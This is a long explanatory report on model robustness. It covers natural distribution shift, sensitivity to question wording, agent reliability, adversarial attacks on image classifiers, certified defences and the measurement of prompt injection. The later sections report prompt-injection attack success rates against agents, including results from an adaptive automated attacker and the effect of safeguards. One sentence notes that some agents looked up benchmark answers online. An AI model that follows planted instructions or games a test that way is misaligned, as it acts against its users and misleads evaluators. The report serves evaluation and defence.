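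The definition of effective robustness also fits newer models less well. The baseline treats ImageNet as the familiar test and ObjectNet as the unfamiliar one. But ImageNet is also somewhat unfamiliar to a model trained on photographs from across the web, so a position above the line may partly mean that ImageNet accuracy understates the model's ability. Taori and colleagues anticipated a version of this problem when they wrote that, for other shifts, the baseline might depend on more than standard accuracy.

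### Language models and the wording of questions

Shift is even harder to define for language models, because developers train them on much of the public web and outsiders seldom know exactly which texts were included. A common substitute is to change how a question with a known answer is written. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight standard benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice, on subjects from school science to graduate-level physics, and the other two involve writing working computer code and solving arithmetic word problems.

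The researchers changed the questions in four ways. Word-level changes include typos, extra spaces, deleted filler words and words split or run together. Padding puts spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the question. Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase. Paraphrasing uses another language model, GPT-4o, to reword the question. None of these changes should alter the right answer. A language model judged samples of every kind, and three experts also labelled the riskiest kinds. Of the judged questions, 99.8% still contained all the crucial information.

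The table shows how many percentage points each model lost on the multiple-choice benchmarks. For each benchmark, Romanou and colleagues took the loss from the most damaging change within a group, then averaged these losses over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
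| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure uses the worst change in its group, so it overstates the effect of an average typo. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, by about 2%. In another test, the same model lost an average of 2.79 points under three of the most damaging word-level changes. Letting it reason step by step before answering made it more accurate overall but reduced that loss only to 2.38 points.

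Combining changes can lower accuracy much more. When Romanou and colleagues applied two changes in a row to MMLU questions, the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fell by up to about 45%.

### How much of a score depends on wording?

An average drop can hide a lot of movement, since a change of wording may turn some wrong answers into right ones while it spoils others. Romanou and colleagues therefore also looked at single questions. Let *Y* be 1 if the model answers question *i* correctly in wording *w*, and 0 if it does not. The total variance of *Y* splits into two parts:

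$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}_w[Y\mid i]\big)}_{\text{item difficulty}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\big[\operatorname{Var}_w(Y\mid i)\big]}_{\text{wording}}$$

The difficulty term is large when the model reliably gets some questions right and others wrong. The wording term measures how often the answer to the same question flips between right and wrong when the wording changes. For example, a model might answer two questions correctly in every wording, get a third wrong in every wording, and get a fourth right in half of the wordings. Its overall accuracy is 62.5%, and the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.234. Only the fourth question adds to the wording term, which is 0.25 divided by four questions, or about 0.063. Wording therefore accounts for 27% of the variance.

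The measured share was more than 25% for the two commercial models and roughly half for most of the open-weight ones (models whose parameters anyone can download). These are upper limits because Romanou and colleagues ran each wording only once. A language model can give different answers to an identical question, so some flips may not have been caused by the wording.

A high share of variance from wording also doesn't have to mean a fragile model. If a model reliably answers nearly every question, differences in difficulty add little variance, so a few answers that change with the wording make up a large part of the total. Wording accounted for over half of the variance on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Romanou and colleagues give much the same explanation for this, that many models had reached a similar level.

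Differences in wording can also change which model looks best. In 63% of cases, a single change altered the order of the six open-weight models on a benchmark. Some of these cases were swaps between two models with nearly equal scores, so the size of the reordering also matters. Padding with quotation marks or blank lines lowered the rank correlation between the old and new order to between 0.63 and 0.67, where 1 means no change. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation mostly left it around 0.9. A buyer can safely ignore a small lead on a leaderboard that used only one wording.

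Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models than the ones in this study, and GPT-5 would probably have done better with more reasoning. The changes are also only stand-ins for natural variation. The typos are a synthetic corruption because a script inserts them by fixed rules, while real users' mistakes depend on their keyboard, first language and understanding of the subject. Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model's paraphrase may make a question easier, because it standardises the language. The small losses in the last column of the table are therefore weak evidence that models cope well with differences in how people phrase things.

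### Agents, broken tools and casual instructions

An agent is a language model that works through a task using tools, such as a web browser or a booking database. Its surroundings can change in more ways than the wording of a question. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used two benchmarks to test agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 research questions that require browsing the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent handles simulated airline customers' requests to book or change flights. The researchers used only the 26 τ-bench tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors.

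They ran every task under normal conditions and then again with one kind of change:

- **Faults.** Each call to a tool had a 20% chance of running into a fault, most often a timeout or a server error.
- **Changed environments.** The tools returned the same information in another format. A departure time of 14:00:00 might become 2:00 PM, and a field called flight_number might become flightNumber.
- **Reworded instructions.** GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals. One question about the population of a capital city ended in "latest census pls".

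The score in each test is the share of its normal accuracy that an agent kept, with a ceiling of 100% for agents that did better after the change:

$$R=\min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy after the change}}{\text{normal accuracy}},\,1\right)$$

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, lists the scores averaged over both benchmarks. Across the 15 agents they were as follows.

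| Test | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| Changed environments | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Reworded instructions | 76% | 87% | 96% |

Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but struggle with casually written requests. The design of the fault test partly explains this. In the published pseudocode, the software around each tool retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. The test injects faults into 20% of calls, and all three retries fail for 10.5% of those, so the agent has to deal with a failure in only about 2% of calls. A service that stayed down for an hour would be a much harder test. The environment test is also mild, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge, because it leaves out events such as a switch to a new version of a tool.

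Rewording instructions did more harm on GAIA than on τ-bench for several models. Scores for reworded instructions on GAIA ranged from 66% to 100%, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the test. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks limit the damage because only a few sequences of actions make sense for any request. An agent that slightly misreads a research question may start with a different web search and drift further from the task with each step. If they are right, a customer-service test will make an agent look more robust than it would be on open-ended work.

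Some agents also looked up GAIA answers in online copies of the benchmark. An agent that does this has little need to understand the instructions, so it could look robust to rewording even if it isn't. The researchers fixed this problem in the scores before publication.

### Are more capable models more robust?

More capable models are usually more robust, if robustness means accuracy under changed conditions. Taori and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on the original ImageNet test set also tended to have higher accuracy on shifted data, with practically no exceptions among the standard models on ImageNetV2. It is less clear whether more capable models also lose less accuracy when conditions change.

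Some of the newer evidence suggests that larger and more recent models cope better. In *Brittlebench*, the loss from word-level changes shrank from 9.3 to 8.5 to 7.5 points as the Qwen models grew from 4 to 8 to 32 billion parameters. The small version of Llama 3.1 lost 21.6 points to padding, and the large version lost 10.5. Rabanser and colleagues also report that robustness generally improves with model size. According to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, GPT-5.2 had a normal accuracy of 60.3% on the airline tasks and kept 87% of it after rewording, while its successor GPT-5.5 had a normal accuracy of 79.5% and kept all of it. There were only 26 tasks, however, so each one accounts for almost four percentage points.

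Other results show that larger or more accurate models are not always more robust. GPT-5 was among the most accurate models in *Brittlebench*, yet with minimal reasoning it lost as much accuracy to word-level changes as the smallest Qwen model. Padding hurt the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model more than twice as much as the 4-billion one. Among the 15 agents, the correlation between normal accuracy and the score for reworded instructions works out at only about 0.12. The agent with the best rewording score, 96%, had a normal accuracy of 50.3%, while the three most accurate agents, all at about 79% or 80%, had rewording scores between 85% and 90%. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) compared 41 small models at working out what a user wants from a short message. The most accurate was a Mistral model, but a Qwen model lost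 the least accuracy on the one set of typos tested.

Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. A score based on the share of accuracy kept can make a weak model look robust because it has little accuracy to lose. Claude 3 Haiku, from early 2024, completed only 20.5% of the airline tasks but has a perfect score for reworded instructions in Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The same kind of score can also favour strong models. In the earlier example, where a shift cut every model's odds to 55% of their original value, the model that started at 80% kept 86% of its accuracy and the one that started at 90% kept 92%, though neither had any effective robustness. Some of the apparent improvement with size could come from this arithmetic. Researchers would have to fit a baseline across many language models to rule this out, as Taori and colleagues did for image classifiers.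 Romanou and colleagues instead report drops, and Rabanser and colleagues report ratios.

Two agents with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. If an agent always fails on the same few kinds of request, its operator can send those to a person, but the operator can't tell which requests to send if the failures change from one day to the next depending on how customers happen to phrase them. Rabanser and colleagues accept that such differences wouldn't matter for a model that is always right. They consider this irrelevant to current models, which are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and they expect developers to keep moving on to harder tasks as models improve.

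## How well do models withstand deliberate attack?

An attacker chooses inputs to make a model fail, unlike a hurried user, whose typos may do so by accident. To test a model against deliberate attack, testers therefore have to search for the inputs that do the most damage, as an attacker would. The result depends on how well they search and on the *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker knows and may change. Image classifiers have the most precise threat models. In the usual one, the attacker has a full copy of the finished model, cannot tamper with its training data, and may add any perturbation to an image up to a size limit ε.

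### Searching for an error with gradients

Training software adjusts a model's parameters using a gradient, which gives how quickly the loss rises or falls as each parameter increases slightly. An attacker can keep the parameters fixed, calculate the gradient for the image's colour values instead, and use it to change those values so that the loss increases.

If the loss were a linear function of the image, one step would be enough. Under an L∞ limit, the attacker would move every colour value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method. A network's loss is not linear, however, so the gradient changes as the image changes, and one long step can miss errors that lie nearby. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many short steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

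$$\delta^{t}=\operatorname{proj}_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta^{t-1}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\,L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here δ is the perturbation, which starts out random and is updated at each step, and θ is the model's parameters. The gradient ∇ is a list with one entry for each colour value. The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative, and α is the length of the step. The projection then cuts back any colour value that has moved more than ε from the original.

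In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) use a limit of 8/255 and steps of 2/255 on the small images of CIFAR-10. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each value by at most 8, in steps of 2. Eight steps can move a value from one end of its allowed range to the other, and the researchers take ten when they attack training images.

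A successful attack proves that the model has an error within the limit, but a failed attack may have missed an error that a better search would find. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training uses the same search as a defence. Its goal is to find parameters for which the average worst-case loss is as low as possible:

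$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the most harmful allowed perturbation of one image. The outer minimum is the developer's problem of choosing the parameters. The expression resembles the earlier formula for worst-case error, but *L* is now a smooth loss that also reflects how confident the model is. A loss that only counts right and wrong answers is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient could not guide the attacker or the developer.

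Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Instead, the training software takes a batch of images, runs a few steps of PGD against the current network, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked versions. It then attacks the next batch from scratch, because perturbations that worked against the old parameters may not work against the new ones. The network learns to withstand the perturbations that this search finds, which may not be the worst ones.

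Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and data. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the usual ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* shows a ResNet-18 whose accuracy on attacked test images jumped when the training software first reduced the size of its parameter updates, at the 100th pass through the data, and then fell significantly as training continued, a problem called robust overfitting. Developers now commonly add millions of synthetic images from generative models so that the network sees fewer repeats. Many also use a loss called TRADES, which lets them choose how to weight clean images against attacked ones.

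### Why early defences looked stronger than they were

Adversarial training removes some of a network's errors, but a defence can also leave the errors in place and interfere with the search for them. For example, a developer might round every colour value to one of a few levels before the image reaches the network. A tiny change in a colour value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. The measured robust accuracy is then high, even though the network has as many errors as before. An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient for the network alone, or use a search that needs no gradient.

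Extreme confidence has a similar effect. If a developer multiplies all of a network's output scores by a large number, its answers stay the same, but the usual loss becomes so close to zero that a computer may round its gradient to exactly zero. Other tests were weak for simpler reasons, such as stopping the attack after too few steps. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports that Carlini and colleagues responded in 2019 with an evaluation checklist. They advised researchers to adapt their attacks to the defence, try several kinds, and check that each attack had run long enough to stop improving.

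AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, turned part of this advice into a standard program. It combines four attacks:

- **A version of PGD that sets its own step size.** It uses the usual loss and accepts any wrong answer.
- **The same method with a different loss.** It aims at particular wrong answers. Its loss divides one difference between output scores by another, so multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect.
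- **A boundary attack.** It looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
- **Square Attack.** It tries random changes and looks only at the model's outputs, so hiding the gradient does not stop it.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that records each model's clean accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack for a stated threat model. AutoAttack consists of four attacks, and a model gets credit for an image only if all four fail. The settings are fixed, so developers cannot make their own defence look stronger by tuning the attack badly.

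For adversarially trained networks, the choice of strong attack now makes little difference to measured accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues note that a 40-step PGD attack gives accuracies only about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that BETA, an attack based on a different formulation of the problem, matches AutoAttack's performance. Agreement between separately designed attacks is good evidence that they miss few errors. The evidence is weaker for an unusual new defence, because developers can keep adjusting it until AutoAttack fails, and AutoAttack does not adapt. The 2019 advice to design a tailored attack still applies to such defences.

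### Can more computing power solve the problem?

CIFAR-10 is an easy dataset by modern standards. Each image is 32 × 32 pixels and shows one of ten things, such as a cat, a ship or a horse, and the best ordinary models classify nearly all the images correctly. But the best accuracy under attack was 71% before the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, who wanted to know whether bigger networks and more data would close the gap.

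They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images each, using image generators of different quality. They then fitted formulas for the loss, known as scaling laws. If the synthetic images were indistinguishable from real ones, their main formula reduces to

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images. (The exponent α is unrelated to the step size above.) The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The constant *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. The researchers estimated *E* at 0.48, and the formula predicts a loss of 0.53 for a training run of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A more flexible formula gave 0.52 and 0.56. Worse synthetic images raise the floor.

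According to the fitted formulas, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its amount of training data. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same computing budget on more images, beat it by about one point. The researchers' best network used a larger budget of over 10²¹ operations and reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% as training scales up. They put human performance at about 90% too, and estimate that reaching it would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of 2024. This estimate is less reliable than the predicted plateau because it extrapolates hundreds of millions of times beyond the largest training run, and so close to the plateau, a slight error in its height would change the required computation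 enormously. Both predictions assume the same family of networks and kind of training. The researchers conclude that scale alone is impractical and that further progress needs better algorithms and designs.

### Do the attacked images still show what the label says?

A plateau below 100% could mean that adversarial training is flawed, or that some attacked images no longer have a right answer. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. The three people then classified the original images.

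On average, the people gave the expected answer for about 64% of the attacked images. Assuming they would also have been right about the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. GPT-4's would be 85.31%. The human figure is close to the predicted plateau.

The researchers judged an image valid if at least two of the four people who classified it gave the expected answer, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the full test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had changed the image so that most of the people chose the same wrong category as the network. An attack on a robust network may have to mislead people too, because small meaningless changes no longer fool the network. Earlier research cited in the paper also found that people are easier to fool with images made to attack robust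 networks.

Three colleagues are a very small sample, and they knew what the study was about. Their accuracy was 25% lower on attacked images than on clean ones, so they must also have misclassified more than a tenth of the clean versions. Perhaps a third of the errors behind the 90% figure would have occurred without any attack. The study is still good evidence that changes within the 8/255 limit can alter what such tiny images show.

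Invalid images explain only part of the network's poor performance. Excluding them raises its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, but it also raises the estimate for people to 96.46%, leaving a gap of about 17 points.

Progress on the leaderboard has been slow since then. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the highest robust accuracy for this CIFAR-10 threat model is 75.28%, achieved by a network that Amini and colleagues published in 2024. Their technique, MeanSparse, modifies a network after training, and their network has the same architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' best one. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the model by Bartoldson and colleagues first, but the two models differ by less than two points. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may have missed later improvements.

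### What protection costs on ordinary images

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy but not how accurate an ordinary model would have been. Bunzel added this comparison for all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. The table shows averages for each of RobustBench's four threat models. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many categories as CIFAR-10, with images of the same size. The last two columns show how many percentage points the robust models' clean accuracy fell below that of the best ordinary model and that of an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture, respectively.

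| Dataset and attack limit | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Shortfall against best | Shortfall against similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The comparison with the best ordinary model shows how much accuracy a buyer gives up by choosing a typical robust model, but it overstates the effect of adversarial training because the best ordinary models also have better designs. Comparing models with similar architectures is fairer. In 94 of 184 cases, Bunzel could not find the accuracy of an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture and used a related one instead. With only the exact matches, the shortfall on CIFAR-100 falls from 17.5 to 14.0 points, and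 the other three shortfalls change by about half a point or less. Some robust models also trained on additional data, which probably raised their clean accuracy and made the shortfall from adversarial training look smaller.

The best robust models do better than these averages. The most robust CIFAR-10 network under the L∞ limit has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model. The most robust ImageNet model has a robust accuracy of 62.12% and a clean accuracy of 78.80%, which is 12.2 points below the best. The loss in clean accuracy has also shrunk over time. The average clean accuracy of newly published robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024.

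Whether the protection is worth its cost depends on how often attackers appear, as Goodfellow argued. Suppose the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model fails on every attacked image, as the ordinary ResNet-18 did in *PRBench*. The most robust network then makes fewer errors overall if attacks make up more than

$$\frac{5.9}{5.9+75.28}\approx 7.3\%$$

of the inputs. The same calculation for ImageNet gives 16.4%. Both figures assume that attackers respect the size limit. The robust model would resist larger changes less often, and the break-even point would be higher.

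### Guarantees from random noise

AutoAttack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and *certificates* give a lower bound. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation up to a certain size can change how the model classifies a particular image. *Randomised smoothing* is the main way to obtain certificates for large networks.

The developer starts with any classifier *f* and builds a second one, *g*, around it. To classify an image, *g* makes many copies, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs *f* on all of them, and returns the most common answer. Let *p* be the probability that *f* gives this answer for a random noisy copy. If *p* is more than one half, then no perturbation with an L2 length below

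$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer of *g*. As before, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 2.33 and the radius *R* is about 1.16.

The proof relies on the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies. When an attacker moves the image by a distance *r*, the whole cloud moves with it, but for a small *r* the new cloud covers almost the same region as the old one. The share of copies that receive the original answer therefore can't drop suddenly. It drops fastest if the decision boundary of *f* is a flat plane at right angles to the attacker's move, and even then it is still

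$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half as long as *r* is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*), so the original answer keeps its majority. Ford and colleagues used the same formula, with 1 − μ in place of *p*, to predict the distance to the nearest error. It gave only an estimate for an ordinary network, but it gives a guarantee for *g* because *g* returns the majority answer among noisy copies.

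Developers can't know *p* exactly, so they estimate a value that it very probably exceeds. If the model gives the same answer for all 1,000 noisy copies, developers can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.9931, which gives a radius of 1.23 at σ = 0.5. If all 100,000 copies agree, the radius grows to 1.91. Larger guarantees need either far more computation or more noise, and noise makes images harder to recognise. At σ = 0.5, the typical change to each colour value is half the full range from black to white.

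A radius of 1.16 is small, because the L2 length adds up changes across the whole image. Turning one black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each, which is a length of √3, or about 1.73. The certificate therefore doesn't cover even a one-pixel white sticker on a black part of a road sign. If the attacker may change every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 1.16 covers all perturbations up to an L∞ size of only about 5/255, compared with the usual test limit of 8/255. For an ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels, the same radius covers changes of less than 1/255 per colour value.

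The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. A smoothed classifier can be certifiably stable while it labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the classifier gets right with at least a stated radius. This share is measured only on images from the test distribution. When the recogniser is used in Germany, the share of right answers may fall, even though each new image can have its own certificate.

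### Measuring attacks on language models

Text has no equivalent of a small change in an image's colour values, and an attacker rarely needs the new text to resemble an existing one. Testers therefore usually define the threat model by the attacker's goal and number of attempts. Much of the testing of agents concerns *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to make it do something its user did not ask for. The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent follows the planted instructions.

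The security company Gray Swan built a benchmark from attacks submitted to public competitions, keeping those that worked on many models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an attack success rate of 0.1% for one attempt and an estimated 1.0% chance of at least one success within 15. For most models from other companies, the chance within 15 attempts was between 24% and 53%. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported 8.5% within 15 attempts for the new model, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

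These results show rapid progress on known attacks but are not a controlled comparison between the two companies. Anthropic left out its protections against prompt injection but kept other filters, which passed 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with its safeguards on. Both models also have successors. Fable 5.2, for example, came out on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

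The number of attempts can matter more than the success rate of a single one. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test of an older model in which one strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The chance of at least one success rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, these figures would be 38% and 99%. The shortfall at 100 attempts suggests that some situations were much harder to attack than others, so an attacker who had failed many times was likely to keep failing.

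OpenAI now applies adversarial training to language models, using an automated attacker in place of PGD. In an internal test, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of indirect attacks and Astra resisted 99.79%, so about one eighteenth as many succeeded against Astra. A model trained against one attacker may learn to recognise only that attacker's methods. OpenAI therefore also used attackers not used in training in its separate tests of attempts to obtain forbidden help, and it reports that Astra improved against them too.

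### What happens when the attacker adapts

Anthropic warns that fixed collections of attacks can create a false sense of security, and its own results show this. Gray Swan also has an automated attacker that learns from its failures. Anthropic used it to test coding agents in 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. It later repeated the test with a version that Gray Swan had trained for longer on more varied attacks. Each cell in the table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All the models could reason before acting.

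| Model | Original attacker | Improved attacker | Improved attacker, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

Opus 5 looked more robust than Fable 5.1 when tested with the original attacker. It looked less robust with the improved attacker, which succeeded against it in nine out of ten attempts. Early defences for image classifiers looked strong for the same reason: nobody had yet searched hard enough for attacks that worked.

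The Fable 5.1 figures don't measure that model alone, because its filters passed most of the requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Without the extra safeguards, every successful attack went through the older model. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 of the improved attacker's requests, and none of those attacks succeeded. This is encouraging, but the filters may have diverted the most dangerous requests, so it doesn't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled the others. For users of the product, the relevant figure is the one that includes the older model.

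Safeguards that inspect incoming material cut the improved attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters. They helped much less when the attacker could keep trying, as it still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions. The attacker had practised on the same scenarios, whereas real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking and may be detected after many failed attempts.

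Results also vary with the agent's task. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, the original attacker succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts, with or without the additional safeguards. In a test of agents that browse the web, 2.64% of attempts succeeded without safeguards, and none of 1,100 succeeded with the strongest ones. However, testers had developed the browser attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and reused them without adapting them to Fable 5.1 or its safeguards, so the test did not measure resistance to tailored attacks.

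## Does robustness to one kind of change bring robustness to the other?

Robustness to one kind of change usually doesn't bring robustness to the other. If the company uses adversarial training to protect its recogniser against small perturbations, the recogniser usually won't get better at reading German signs. Adversarial training helps with a few kinds of natural shift and makes performance worse on others. Models that do well under natural shift, in turn, have almost no resistance to attack unless their training included attacks.

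### Do synthetic tests predict natural robustness?

Taori and colleagues checked whether models that withstand synthetic changes also have effective robustness, meaning higher accuracy under natural shift than their standard accuracy predicts. The table shows the correlations, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Natural test set | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to small attacks |
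|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single video frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single video frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

The synthetic tests are nearly useless for predicting robustness on the two sets of photographs. Corruption tests were better predictors for video frames, perhaps because these frames often contain blur and compression artefacts that some of the corruptions imitate. For example, training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images raised its accuracy on the YTBB frames by 6.3 points. Such gains did not appear consistently on the other natural test sets.

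Even when a synthetic test predicts robustness to natural shifts, training on the same kind of images may not improve that robustness. Scores on brightened or blurred images were among the better predictors of robustness on new datasets, but models trained on such images had no substantial effective robustness on those datasets. Training on one corruption mostly failed to improve robustness even to other corruptions.

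### Steadier answers but fewer right ones

Adversarial training makes answers steadier across near-identical video frames, but it can still lower accuracy. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the worst-frame test described earlier, adversarially trained models had positive effective robustness (6.7 points on average), but the ResNet-50 versions had negative relative robustness (−8.5). Taori and colleagues found the same pattern on YTBB-Robust, with 4.9 and −0.7 points. The averages cover different groups of models, but that doesn't explain the opposite signs, because the ResNet-50 versions alone also had positive effective robustness, with 4.3 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 3.9 on YTBB-Robust.

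Both results can be true because a hardened network can beat ordinary models of its own, reduced accuracy and still do worse than the ResNet-50 it came from. In the earlier notation, with *f* for the ordinary network and *f′* for the hardened one, the definitions give

$$\tau(f')=\underbrace{\rho(f')-\rho(f)}_{\text{gain in steadiness}}+\underbrace{\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f'))-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))}_{\text{loss from lower ordinary accuracy}}$$

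If the ordinary ResNet-50 lies on the baseline, ρ(*f*) is zero and the published averages imply the size of the last term:

$$-8.5=4.3-12.8\qquad\text{and}\qquad -0.7=3.9-4.6$$

On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the lower accuracy on original frames would by itself have lowered the score by 12.8 points, and the steadier answers recovered only 4.3. On YTBB-Robust, the two effects nearly cancelled out. Adversarial training now reduces ordinary accuracy less than it did in 2020, so newer networks might show a net gain on this test, but these results can't show whether they do.

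### How adversarial training can increase reliance on the background

The negative correlation on ObjectNet is weak, but theory gives a reason to expect some harm there. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) distinguishes spurious features from *core* features, which determine the right answer. If a model uses only core features, an attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on them. If the model also uses spurious features, the attacker has to spread a limited perturbation over more features, so each one changes less.

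A small invented case shows how this works. A program should output +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, based on two numbers. The core number describes the bird's body and always equals the right answer. The spurious number describes how watery the background is, and in the training data it is always 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low. The program multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. If θ is the list of weights and *x* the list of numbers, an attacker with a budget of ε can raise the error to

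$$|y-\theta\cdot x|+\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q$$

The last factor is the ordinary length of the weight vector for an attack with an L2 limit, and the sum of the absolute weights for an attack with an L∞ limit. Putting all the weight on the core number makes both equal to 1. Splitting the weight evenly, with 0.5 on each number, reduces the length to 0.71 but leaves the sum at 1, so it weakens an L2 attack but not an L∞ attack.

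The scale of the background number also matters. If the number and its error were both three times as large, a weight of one sixth would have the same effect on the output as 0.5 did before. The sum of the weights would fall to 0.67, so relying on the background would now help against an L∞ attack too. The table gives the average errors for ε = 0.6. The last column shows the errors without an attack when waterbirds are on land and landbirds are on water.

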